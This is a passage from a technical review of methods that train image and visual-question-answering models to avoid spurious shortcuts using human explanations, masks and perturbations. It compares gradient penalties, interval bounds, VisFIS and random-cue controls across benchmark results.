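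The four-point drop on the original images is to be expected, since the agar did help predict the label. The edited images are artificial, so results on them can't show how the network would do in a field. But those results are good evidence that the network relied less on the agar. They are better evidence than the improved heat maps, because the team used those maps to choose the penalty's strength.

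The same correction didn't work fully on ordinary colour versions of the images. The team tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, and the network still used the background in some runs. The corrected network for the full data relied mainly on wavelengths that ordinary colour images lack. A correction can take away a bad reason, but the model then needs other evidence in the input to replace it. (Researchers have since used the plant images to compare other methods.)

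### Six methods on the same benchmarks

Friedrich and colleagues divide XIL into four components. "Select" chooses the examples, and "Explain" produces the attributions. "Obtain" collects a person's correction and converts it into a usable form, such as a mask or a set of counterexamples. "Revise" changes the model through either the loss or the training data.

They used this scheme to compare six methods. All six selected examples at random and got corrections from known shortcut positions, not from people, so the comparison is mostly about Explain and Revise.

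On the clothing pictures with grey squares, a network without corrections scored 58.3%, while one trained and tested without the squares scored 89.1%. The table shows how many points each method added when the masks were correct, covered half of the correct region, or marked an arbitrary region. The last column gives the training time, which was 95 seconds for the ordinary network.

| Method | Correct masks | Half masks | Arbitrary masks | Seconds |
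|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 | 489 |
| Grad-CAM penalty (Schramowski and colleagues) | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 | 284 |
| Influence penalty (Shao and colleagues) | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 | 1,205 |
| CDEP (Rieger and colleagues) | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 | 445 |
| HINT (Selvaraju and colleagues) | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 | 341 |
| Counterexamples (Teso and Kersting) | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 | 179 |

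Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete corrections work nearly as well as complete ones. That is roughly true of four of the methods on Decoy MNIST, where the gradient penalty gained 19.6 points with half masks and 19.9 with full ones, but it overstates the results on the clothing pictures. Counterexamples lost most of their benefit because half of the square remained in every copy and still indicated the label.

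HINT was the only method whose masks marked the relevant region. Rewarding a network for attending to the clothing doesn't stop it from also using the square. Friedrich and colleagues don't explain why HINT did so much better with half masks. Arbitrary masks made training with the influence penalty collapse in some runs.

All these figures are probably optimistic for the methods that add a penalty or reward to the loss. Friedrich and colleagues set the strength of that term to the value that gave the best test accuracy, and the test images had random shades. A developer who had such images would already know about the shortcut.

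The gradient penalty also needed the fewest corrections. A few dozen randomly chosen masks were enough to overcome the squares, while counterexamples required many more. In another test, the researchers trained a network normally for 50 epochs (passes through the data) before correcting it. Accuracy recovered with every method except CDEP and the influence penalty, so a team may be able to repair a model without retraining it from scratch.

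No method had improved accuracy on the skin photographs, but correcting one shortcut there revealed another. After the team penalised the model for using the coloured patches, the heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which the researchers had not known about. Masks drawn in advance would have missed these corners, which is a practical reason to repeat the loop.

Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023), in *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback*, also simulated the feedback, because getting it from doctors is slow and expensive. They built the corrections from existing masks of features that dermatologists look for. Training on labels and corrections together raised the overlap between explanations and masks from 0.10 to 0.127, where 1 is a perfect match. Average sensitivity (the share of each class that the model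 identifies) stayed at 0.70. When they trained on the corrections alone, overlap rose to 0.18 but sensitivity fell to 0.66. The gain in plausibility was small, and the experiment gives no evidence about out-of-distribution accuracy.

### Whether people notice a shortcut

Simulated users know what to correct, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested real users in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment. Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

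Participants who didn't know about the shortcut gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned about the shortcut, the median fell to 2 with TCAV, a method that measures how much a named concept affects a class, but stayed at 3 with heat maps and with lists of influential training examples. TCAV can test only concepts someone thinks to name, so it is of little use for detecting a shortcut nobody suspects.

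Heat maps can also wrongly suggest that a model uses a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with an ideal map that highlighted only a text tag pasted onto the photographs. On a scale where identical images score 1, the similarity was 0.71 for dog-breed models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. A person looking at such a map could easily correct a model for something it wasn't doing. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the attribution methods reliably revealed it.

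*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score explanation methods. A high score would suggest that a method's explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a person would still have to notice it.

### The quality and cost of corrections

People are much better at correcting a model's explanations when they know what a good explanation looks like. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 participants in total. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier, which was in fact fictitious, had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

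In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images, and their final boxes covered 76% of the true face area on average. The figure was 88% for easy images and 62% for difficult ones. It was 80% when the original box was correct and 69% when it was wrong. This gap may come from the scoring rather than from wrong explanations misleading people, because confirming a correct box gives a perfect score, while dragging a box by hand nearly always leaves a small error.

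Pesenti and colleagues mainly tested whether the order of the images matters, since earlier research had found that people who see a system succeed early rely on it too much. The effects were small. On difficult images where the model's box was wrong, participants' final boxes overlapped with it by 19% when most errors came early and by 24% when most came late. In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. The order of the sessions had no significant effect on agreement with the model.

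These results are encouraging for simple corrections, which took at most four minutes for 40 images. But participants knew that the box belonged on the face, and finding a face takes no expertise. The plant physiologist had a harder job, because even an expert can't say what a valid explanation looks like for an infected leaf without spots.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) estimates annotation costs from a commercial price list, at 1.2 cents for an image label and 3.6 cents for marking an important region. It reports that explanations reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of at least three, and sometimes ten, and concludes that paying for labels and explanations is more cost-efficient than collecting more labels. A threefold reduction doesn't support that conclusion for a team that starts with unlabelled images. A label and a region together cost 4.8 cents, as much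 as four labels, so the team saves money only if explanations reduce the number of examples by more than a factor of four. The comparison changes if the data contain a shortcut that more labels would not reveal.

### Misleading explanations and trust

A poor explanation can leave people with a worse understanding of a model than no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which 1,150 participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. Uninformative explanations made them worse at it. Teso and Kersting expect a similar problem at the start of training, when the model has learned little and its explanations can be arbitrarily bad. They suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds.

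Correcting a model also seems to lower users' trust in it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) used a simulated system that detected objects in images. Participants who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Ragan, 2026) reports the same result from three experiments on tasks with an objectively correct answer.

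One possible reason is that correcting a system draws attention to its mistakes. CAIPI could make this worse, because it shows people the examples the model is least certain about and therefore most likely to get wrong. Whatever the cause, users' trust is a poor measure of whether a correction has worked.

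## Masking and perturbing the input instead

A mask can also mark which parts of an input to change during training, a method that needs no attributions. If the background of a photograph doesn't affect whether it shows a cow, a program can alter the background and still train the model to answer "cow". CAIPI's counterexamples are a few such edited copies of each corrected example. Contrast documents were an early form of the idea, but they removed evidence and required the model to give a lower score. For some language datasets, people instead rewrite a text until its label changes.

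### Searching for the most harmful change

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, look for the change to the irrelevant part that does the most damage. Their masks mark irrelevant features with a 1, and training minimises

Σₙ { ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α max ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ), yₙ) },

where the maximum runs over all changes ε that move no feature by more than κ. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so relevant features stay as they were. The first term is the usual loss and the second is the loss on the worst altered version of the example, with weight α. This is a "min-max" objective, because training minimises a loss that the change ε maximises. Developers use similar objectives to protect models against malicious changes to an input, but there the change can affect every feature.

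Finding the exact worst change is impractical for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations. The simplest adds random noise to the marked features several times and averages the losses. It is easy to program, but random changes are rarely close to the worst one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst change in repeated steps. Each step moves the marked features in the direction that increases the loss, then pulls back any feature that has moved further than κ. Heo and colleagues used seven steps. The search can still miss the worst change.

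Interval bounds avoid the search. The program gives each marked feature a range of values and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. Suppose a relevant feature x is 2 and a shortcut s can be anything from −1 to 1. Two hidden units compute max(0, x + s) and max(0, x − s), so each lies between 1 and 3. If the output is their sum, the calculated range is 2 to 6, although the true output is always 4 because s cancels. The calculated range can therefore be much too wide, and this gets worse in larger networks. For a classifier, the program combines the lowest score in the correct class's range with the highest score in every other class's range, and trains the network to choose correctly even with those scores.

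On photographs of skin lesions, training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training. Training took 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and 4.9 times as long with PGD.

### Why a zero gradient is not enough

The gradient penalty controls a model's slope at the training points, but the output can still change between them. Take a shortcut s that equals −1 or 1 in every training example, and suppose it affects the output through

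f(s) = (3s − s³)/2.

The derivative, 3(1 − s²)/2, is zero at both training values, so there is no penalty. But f still rises from −1 to 1 between them, so the model can rely on the shortcut.

A smoother function can rise less between the two points. If the slope of f never changes faster than a rate M, the rise is at most M. The cubic above has M = 3, and a limit of M = 0.1 would keep the rise to at most 0.1. But a developer usually can't make a network smooth in the shortcut alone. Weight decay, the standard tool, shrinks all the parameters, so it also weakens the response to relevant features.

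Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, which are statistical models of unknown functions. Their example has two input features, and the second is the shortcut. A length scale for each feature sets how far one must move along it before the output changes much. The inverse square of each length scale has a Gamma prior with mean a/b, so a small a/b means a smooth function. They then fit the function with the added information that its derivative with respect to the shortcut is zero at every training point. Theorem 1 gives

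f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δa/b) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵),

where Θ stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The practical conclusion is that making the function insensitive to the shortcut everywhere requires a very small a/b, and therefore strong smoothing. The proof assumes that δ is small compared with the distance to the training points, and Θ hides the constants, so the result is more useful for showing what the change depends on than for calculating its size.

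Theorem 2 concerns training on altered inputs:

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C(a/b)δ_max f_max.

Here f_max is the largest output, and δ_max is the furthest that any input lies from the training data along the shortcut. C measures how much of the input space the training missed. It is the greatest distance, along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest one where the model's loss is very small. If training succeeds for every possible value of the shortcut, C is zero and the output can't change. Smoothness still helps, since a/b appears in this bound too, but a developer can reduce C instead. This requires a κ large enough to reach the values the shortcut will take once the model is in use.

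Heo and colleagues checked the argument on a small network with two input features. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary did not depend on the shortcut near the training points but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. Training with interval bounds gave a nearly straight boundary without weight decay.

### The problem with many irrelevant features

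Altering the input has a weakness of its own, which Heo and colleagues demonstrate with a linear model. Suppose the target is y, and each of D irrelevant features equals y exactly in the training data. The one relevant feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the fitted weights are

1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature, and K/(D + K) for the relevant one.

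With K = 10, the relevant feature loses almost all its influence as D grows:

| Irrelevant features | Weight of the relevant feature | Total weight of irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

This happens because independent noise averages out. The mean of 1,000 noisy copies of y has a noise variance of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the relevant feature, so the model does better by using the copies. An image background can contain thousands of pixels that reveal the label.

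By the same calculation, raising the noise variance to 100 would bring the relevant feature's weight back to 0.5 when D = 1,000. The proof also covers only random noise. The worst change would push all the copies in the same direction, so its effects would not average out. For the other two approximations, Heo and colleagues argue less formally that the worst change is harder to find or bound when there are many irrelevant features, so a model may keep some of its dependence on those features. They therefore also tried adding the gradient penalty to the min-max objective.

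### Results on known shortcuts

The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. This is the accuracy on the group of test examples where the model is least accurate. For Decoy-MNIST, the groups are the ten digits, and for the plant data, they are the two classes. For skin lesions, they are cancers, harmless lesions with a coloured patch, and harmless lesions without one.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
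|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The most striking gain is on a version of Decoy-MNIST that is harder than the 2017 one. Its decoy is coloured and fills half the image, on either side of the digit, whereas the 2017 decoy was a small grey square in a corner. Heo and colleagues made the change because all the methods had done equally well on an earlier version. The decoy indicates the correct digit in the training images but a wrong one in the test images.

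The validation images had misleading decoys too, so the team could choose settings by their out-of-distribution accuracy. Developers often lack such images, and accuracy depended heavily on the settings. With PGD and the gradient penalty combined, worst-group accuracy fell from 95.8% to 57.2% when the penalty was close to zero, and to 30.0% when the perturbation limit was 0.1 instead of 3. The score for the gradient penalty alone is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 21.5% to 36.2%, below the 46.2% in the main results.

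The networks' gradients suggest why the combination worked. The gradient penalty reduced the gradients on the decoy to a median size of 0.0023, but they were still about a quarter as large as those on the digit. The penalty had apparently made the network less sensitive to both. With interval bounds, the gradients on the decoy were much larger, at 6.7, but only a twentieth as large as those on the digit.

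Combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds has a smaller advantage on an easier dataset. Ghitu and colleagues reran the methods on a version of Decoy-MNIST where ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%. The gradient penalty reached 85.4% alone and 88.1% with interval bounds.

Heo and colleagues replaced the background of the plant test images with an average colour. All the networks did worse when they added strong noise to the background instead, so resistance to one change in the background didn't guarantee resistance to another. Worst-group accuracy with the noise was 22.0% with ordinary training, 34.8% with the gradient penalty, and 50.8% with PGD and the penalty.

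On skin lesions, training with PGD and the gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without patches from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%, so a clinic might reasonably prefer the original network. The corrected networks still used the patches. When the team painted over the patches in photographs of harmless lesions, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD and from 98.5% to 81.6% for interval bounds, though these results varied widely between runs.

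Ghitu and colleagues, who include two of the 2023 paper's authors, combine the two approaches in their penalty on gradients across a neighbourhood of each training image:

λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖,

where the maximum runs over small changes ξ. If the largest shortcut gradient in the neighbourhood never exceeds δ, moving the shortcut by a distance r within it can change the output by at most δr, so the model can't hide a steep section between training points. With interval bounds, worst-group accuracy on the plants was 82.3%, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier method in their tests. On Decoy-MNIST, masks for a fifth of the training examples were enough to overcome the shortcut.

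### How many explanations a constraint needs

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) studies how many explained examples it takes before a constraint also holds on new inputs. The easiest case is a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w at every input, so one correct gradient determines w, and the labels only have to determine b.

A network can satisfy a constraint on every explained example and violate it elsewhere. Let φ(h, x), a number from 0 to 1, measure how badly model h violates the constraint on input x. If h satisfies the constraint on k randomly chosen examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average violation on new inputs is at most

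2R_k(G) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2k)).

G is the set of violation patterns that the available models can produce. Its Rademacher complexity, R_k(G), measures how well those patterns can match random noise on k examples, and is larger for more flexible models and more intricate constraints. With δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.15 for 100 explained examples and 0.05 for 1,000.

The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so a developer may need far fewer examples. For k = 1, the second term alone exceeds 1, so the formula guarantees nothing, even though one example is enough for the linear model.

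The guarantee also assumes that some learnable rule connects the explained examples to new ones. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of penalising a digit classifier's gradients on the background, which the masks mark only in the training images. The guarantee holds if a small network could learn to predict how badly a classifier violates the constraint on a new image. If the masks followed no pattern, adding more of them would not help with an unmarked image.

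A constraint can reduce the number of labels needed because it rules out some models that the labels would otherwise have to rule out. Pukdee and colleagues calculate the reduction for linear models whose inputs lie evenly on a high-dimensional sphere. Knowing the direction of the weights to within a small angle of τ radians multiplies the complexity term in the error bound by about τ. That term shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so τ = 0.1 gives the same value with a hundredth of the labels. Networks with one hidden layer need a tighter constraint. With 100 hidden units and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most 10, the constraint improves on the standard bound only if the gradients are within about 0.07 of the correct ones almost everywhere.

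A wrong constraint can also rule out the best models. The benefit of a constraint fades as labels accumulate, since a good model can eventually be learned from labels alone. But this applies to new data from the same distribution as the training data, and a mask could remain useful for out-of-distribution data however large the training set is.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested rough explanations on text from YouTube and Yelp. The explanations came from simple rules written by experts, such as treating the word "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Each round of training first found a model close to the current one that better satisfied the constraint. It then used the labels and that model's predictions for 500 unlabelled texts to train a new model. With explanations for 150 texts, this method was more accurate than an ordinary explanation penalty for most of the label counts they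 tried.

### Showing only the evidence, or everything else

Masks that mark the relevant parts also allow training on the evidence alone and on the input without it. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, add both to two penalties on attributions, for models that answer questions about images. Each image reaches the model as a list of detected objects, with a vector for each. Besides the usual loss, VisFIS has four objectives:

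- **Sufficiency:** with only the relevant objects visible, the model should still give the correct answer.
- **Uncertainty:** with only the irrelevant objects visible, the model should give every answer the same probability.
- **Invariance:** the attributions of irrelevant objects should be zero.
- **Alignment:** the attributions should be proportional to human importance scores, as measured by cosine similarity.

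Training minimises a weighted sum of the five losses. The program hides an object by setting every entry in its vector to −1. When the team trained with sufficiency and alignment, validation accuracy was 70.7% with this replacement, 68.6% with zeros, and 46.1% when they shuffled the numbers among the hidden objects.

Ying and colleagues made out-of-distribution test sets by changing how often each type of question appeared. The table gives accuracy on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks, GQA has photographs with masks derived from the programs that generated the questions, and VQA-HAT has human attention maps.

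| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Hiding random objects | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT (Selvaraju and colleagues) | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR (Wu and Mooney) | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random masks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS was the best method on all three, and with random masks it did worse than training on labels alone. This is good evidence that the method as a whole uses the information in the masks. The gain was much smaller for a stronger model already trained on other images and text. Its accuracy on CLEVR-XAI rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

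The four objectives don't depend on the masks equally. Used alone on CLEVR-XAI, alignment added 4.8 points, sufficiency 4.1, invariance 2.1 and uncertainty 1.5. But hiding random objects added 2.3 points, so more than half of the gain from sufficiency may not need human knowledge. Ying and colleagues also gave random masks to one objective at a time and correct masks to the rest. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when sufficiency had the random masks, but was 44.2% when invariance had them. The invariance penalty evidently helped for some reason other than knowing which objects were irrelevant. (In a 2026 test with planted shortcuts, Dembinsky and colleagues found average gains of up to 4.8 points from sufficiency, but at most 1.6 from the attribution objectives.)

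Ying and colleagues also tried to get invariance by changing the input. They showed the model the relevant objects with and without a random selection of irrelevant ones, and trained it to give the same output for both. Accuracy fell from 36.8% to 35.9%, whereas the attribution penalty raised it to 38.9%. Heo and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite, but the two methods differ. Ying and colleagues compared the model's outputs with each other instead of with the correct answer, and they didn't search for the most harmful change.

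### When plausible explanations go with correct answers

Across the models that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI, average plausibility had a correlation of only 0.14 with accuracy, although earlier researchers had assumed that training on rationales improves accuracy by making a model's explanations more plausible. Ying and colleagues then compared plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy for 4 million individual predictions. To measure faithfulness, they kept only the objects that an explanation rated highest, or removed them. If the explanation is faithful, the model's confidence should stay high with only those objects and fall without them.

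Among the most faithful explanations, the most plausible ones accompanied correct answers about 90% of the time, and the least plausible ones about 12.5% of the time. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. These figures come from curves fitted to the predictions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not be causal. Still, developers have a reason to check whether an explanation is faithful before treating its plausibility as a sign that the answer is correct.

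Ying and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use masks to predict out-of-distribution accuracy without out-of-distribution data. They measured how well each of about 100 models met the goals of sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance on ordinary test data. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and adding the three measures gave 0.85. They therefore don't recommend the measures as a substitute for out-of-distribution tests. Ordinary accuracy isn't a safe substitute either when the data contain a strong shortcut.

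## Tests of what causes the gains in image tasks

A model trained on rationales may become more accurate for reasons unrelated to their content. An explanation penalty adds an extra training goal, which can reduce overfitting no matter which regions the masks mark. Researchers can test for this by replacing the rationales with wrong or random ones, or by measuring directly which parts of the input the model uses.

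### Random cues in visual question answering

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined HINT and SCR, which train a model to be more sensitive to the objects people consider relevant to a question. Both had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, where the most common answers differ between training and testing. Shrestha and colleagues reproduced the gains, then trained the same models with "irrelevant" and random cues. For the irrelevant cues, they reversed the human scores, so an object with an importance of 0.9 got 0.1. For the random cues, they drew each score at random between 0 and 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

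| Training | Cues | VQA-CPv2, training questions | VQA-CPv2, test questions | VQA-CPv2, yes/no test questions | VQAv2, validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT | Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT | Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT | Random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% | 59.5% |
| SCR | Human | 75.9% | 49.1% | 70.3% | 61.3% |
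| SCR | Irrelevant | 75.7% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 59.1% |
| SCR | Random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 74.7% | 61.4% |
| Zero-score penalty | None | 78.0% | 48.9% | 69.8% | 62.6% |

Bad cues worked as well as human ones, with no statistically significant differences between versions of the same method. Any two versions of HINT were both right or both wrong on at least 89% of the test questions, compared with 81% to 84% for a version of HINT and the baseline. Redrawing the random scores on every pass through the data also made no difference, so the gains didn't depend on directing the model to the same objects each time.

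Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the methods kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training questions but less common in the test questions. A model that has learned to answer "no" by default therefore does badly on the test, and anything that weakens this tendency will help. The results fit this account. Every method lowered accuracy on the training questions, by 6 to 14 points, and nearly all the improvement on the test came from yes/no questions. On VQAv2, where answers are about equally common in training and validation, every method did worse than the baseline.

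The zero-score penalty was a direct test of the account. Shrestha and colleagues took 1% of the training questions and pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero, including the correct one:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ BCE(P, 0).

P holds the model's scores for all answers, A holds the target scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes/no prediction. If an answer's target is a, the score that minimises this loss is a/(1 + λ) instead of a. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would not change which answer ranked highest, so the benefit presumably came from disrupting what the model had already learned. Accuracy rose to 48.9%, almost as high as with SCR, and the model needed no information about the pictures.

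The totals were nearly equal, but SCR did slightly better with human cues than with random ones on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. It scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, against 47.2% for the baseline. Human cues may therefore have limited the damage that SCR did to the model's other abilities, but they raised the score less than a point above the baseline.

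The team also checked whether correct answers depended on the right objects, by finding the object to which each correct answer was most sensitive. Even with human cues, this object was not among the three most relevant in 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. Models trained with bad cues did even worse on this test, so the human cues had improved the attributions somewhat, but without a matching gain in accuracy. These percentages are less reliable than the accuracy figures because they assume that the sensitivities faithfully reflect which objects the model used.

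This is strong evidence that HINT and SCR did not need correct cues to succeed on VQA-CPv2, but other methods may still learn from rationales. When Ying and colleagues ran the same kind of control on VisFIS, random masks removed its gains. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) also reports that accurate masks improve generalisation on image benchmarks and that poor masks make predictions worse.

### A test set that reverses the training answers

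VQA-CPv2 makes accidental gains unusually easy. Teney, Kafle and colleagues explain in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) that the dataset's creators grouped questions by their first few words and their answer, then assigned whole groups to either training or testing. An answer that is common for one type of question in training therefore tends to be rare for that type in testing, and vice versa.

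To show how much this matters, they wrote a program that ignores the picture and guesses at random, favouring the answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on counting questions, higher than any published method in their comparison. On all other questions it scored almost zero.

They also noticed that the training questions with human attention maps have answers distributed more like those in the test set. Extra training on those questions could help regardless of the cues, which is another possible reason random cues worked. It can't be the whole explanation, because training with the zero-score penalty still reached 48.5% when Shrestha and colleagues drew a new random 1% of the questions for each pass.

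Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend leaving out the yes/no and counting questions, and also testing the same trained model on 8,000 questions held out from the training set. Researchers had usually retrained the model on VQAv2 to check its in-distribution accuracy, which hid much of the drop in accuracy. In one of their tests, a regulariser similar to published ones raised accuracy on the test set from 38.8% to 55.4% but lowered it on the held-out questions from 64.7% to 54.2%.

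### When the relevant object is missing

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that earlier tests gave these methods little chance to work, because the program that detects objects for the model may have missed the relevant object or misidentified it. If the program has labelled a cow as a dog, training the model to rely on that detection won't help it learn to recognise cows.

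Reich and Schultz measured the problem on GQA-CP-large, a photo question-answering dataset whose answer frequencies differ between training and testing. Only 30% of the training questions and 26% of the out-of-distribution test questions came with all the relevant information. The usual method, which finds relevant objects by their position in the picture, marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but an average of only 2.6 matched in both position and content.

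They corrected the training data by adding missing objects and fixing wrong ones, using the dataset's annotations. They left the test data unchanged, but reported separate results for questions whose object lists were complete. The table gives OOD accuracy for the same type of model that Shrestha and colleagues used. "Attention alignment" trains the model's attention weights to match the human scores.

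| Method | Usual training data, all questions | Usual training data, complete questions | Corrected training data, complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 41.8% | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 42.9% | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Attention alignment | 42.3% | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| VisFIS | 44.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% |

With the usual training data, only VisFIS improved accuracy on the full test. With corrected data and complete questions, all four methods improved accuracy by 1.6 to 6.3 points over training without them. Correcting the data alone, without any of these methods, added 6.6 points, so accurate inputs helped at least as much as the best use of rationales.

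These results suggest that poor object detection had hidden some of the benefit of rationales. They don't overturn Shrestha and colleagues' findings about HINT and SCR, because Reich and Schultz used a different dataset and did not train with random cues. The gains from HINT and SCR were also small and mostly disappeared with a more powerful model. On that model, VisFIS added 2.8 points and SCR 0.1, while HINT lowered accuracy by 2.2. Corrected data gave no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, which has sparser annotations. Few developers could apply the correction, because it requires a detailed list of what each picture contains.

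In a follow-up, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz found that models can also pass OOD tests without using the relevant objects. The standard model answered 44.6% of the OOD questions in GQA-CP-large correctly, and about two thirds of those correct answers did not depend on the relevant objects.

They therefore built a test that is hard to pass without using the picture. They took questions whose answer was an object, such as "cat", and changed that object in the model's input to a dog, a bird or another animal, but kept the question the same. The standard model's accuracy was 16.3%, of which only 3.7 percentage points came from correct answers that didn't depend on the relevant objects. Training on corrected object lists, without any explanation penalty, raised accuracy to 64.4%.

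### Crosses and chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, asked whether methods that improve OOD performance do so by moving attributions to the right place. (The final version appeared in 2021.) They compared ordinary training with five methods that use masks marking the relevant region:

- **Masked** trains on images whose pixels outside the region have been shuffled, and tests on intact images.
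- **ActDiff** shows the network both the intact image x and the shuffled version x′, and adds λ‖o(x) − o(x′)‖ to the loss, where o is the network's activations in one layer.
- **Adversarial** trains another network to tell from the activations whether the image was shuffled, and trains the first network to make this impossible.
- **GradMask** penalises the gradient, outside the region, of the difference between the two class scores. Unlike the 2017 gradient penalty, it does not fade as the two classes become equally likely.
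- **Gradient penalty** is the 2017 method of Ross and colleagues.

Their synthetic task was to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In training, every image with one cross also had a small box in the bottom left corner, and every image with two crosses had a box in the bottom right. In the validation and test images the boxes swapped sides, so a network that relied on them would have an AUC of 0, as the network with ordinary training did. The Masked, ActDiff and Adversarial networks learned the real task, although the Adversarial network was hard to train. GradMask and the gradient penalty stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance.

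On this task, networks with better-placed attributions generally had higher AUCs. But the Masked network classified the images well even though its attributions still highlighted the box.

For the first medical task, detecting an enlarged heart, Viviano and colleagues combined X-rays from two imaging centres. In the training set, they drew 90% of the patients with the condition from one centre and 90% of those without it from the other. They reversed this pattern in the validation and test sets. The mask marked a large circle as relevant and left out the edges, where the centres' images differed visibly.

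The other task was detecting pneumonia from X-rays. The shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks marked boxes that experts had drawn around signs of disease. The table gives test AUC and the overlap between input gradients and masks, where 1 is a perfect match. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
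|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
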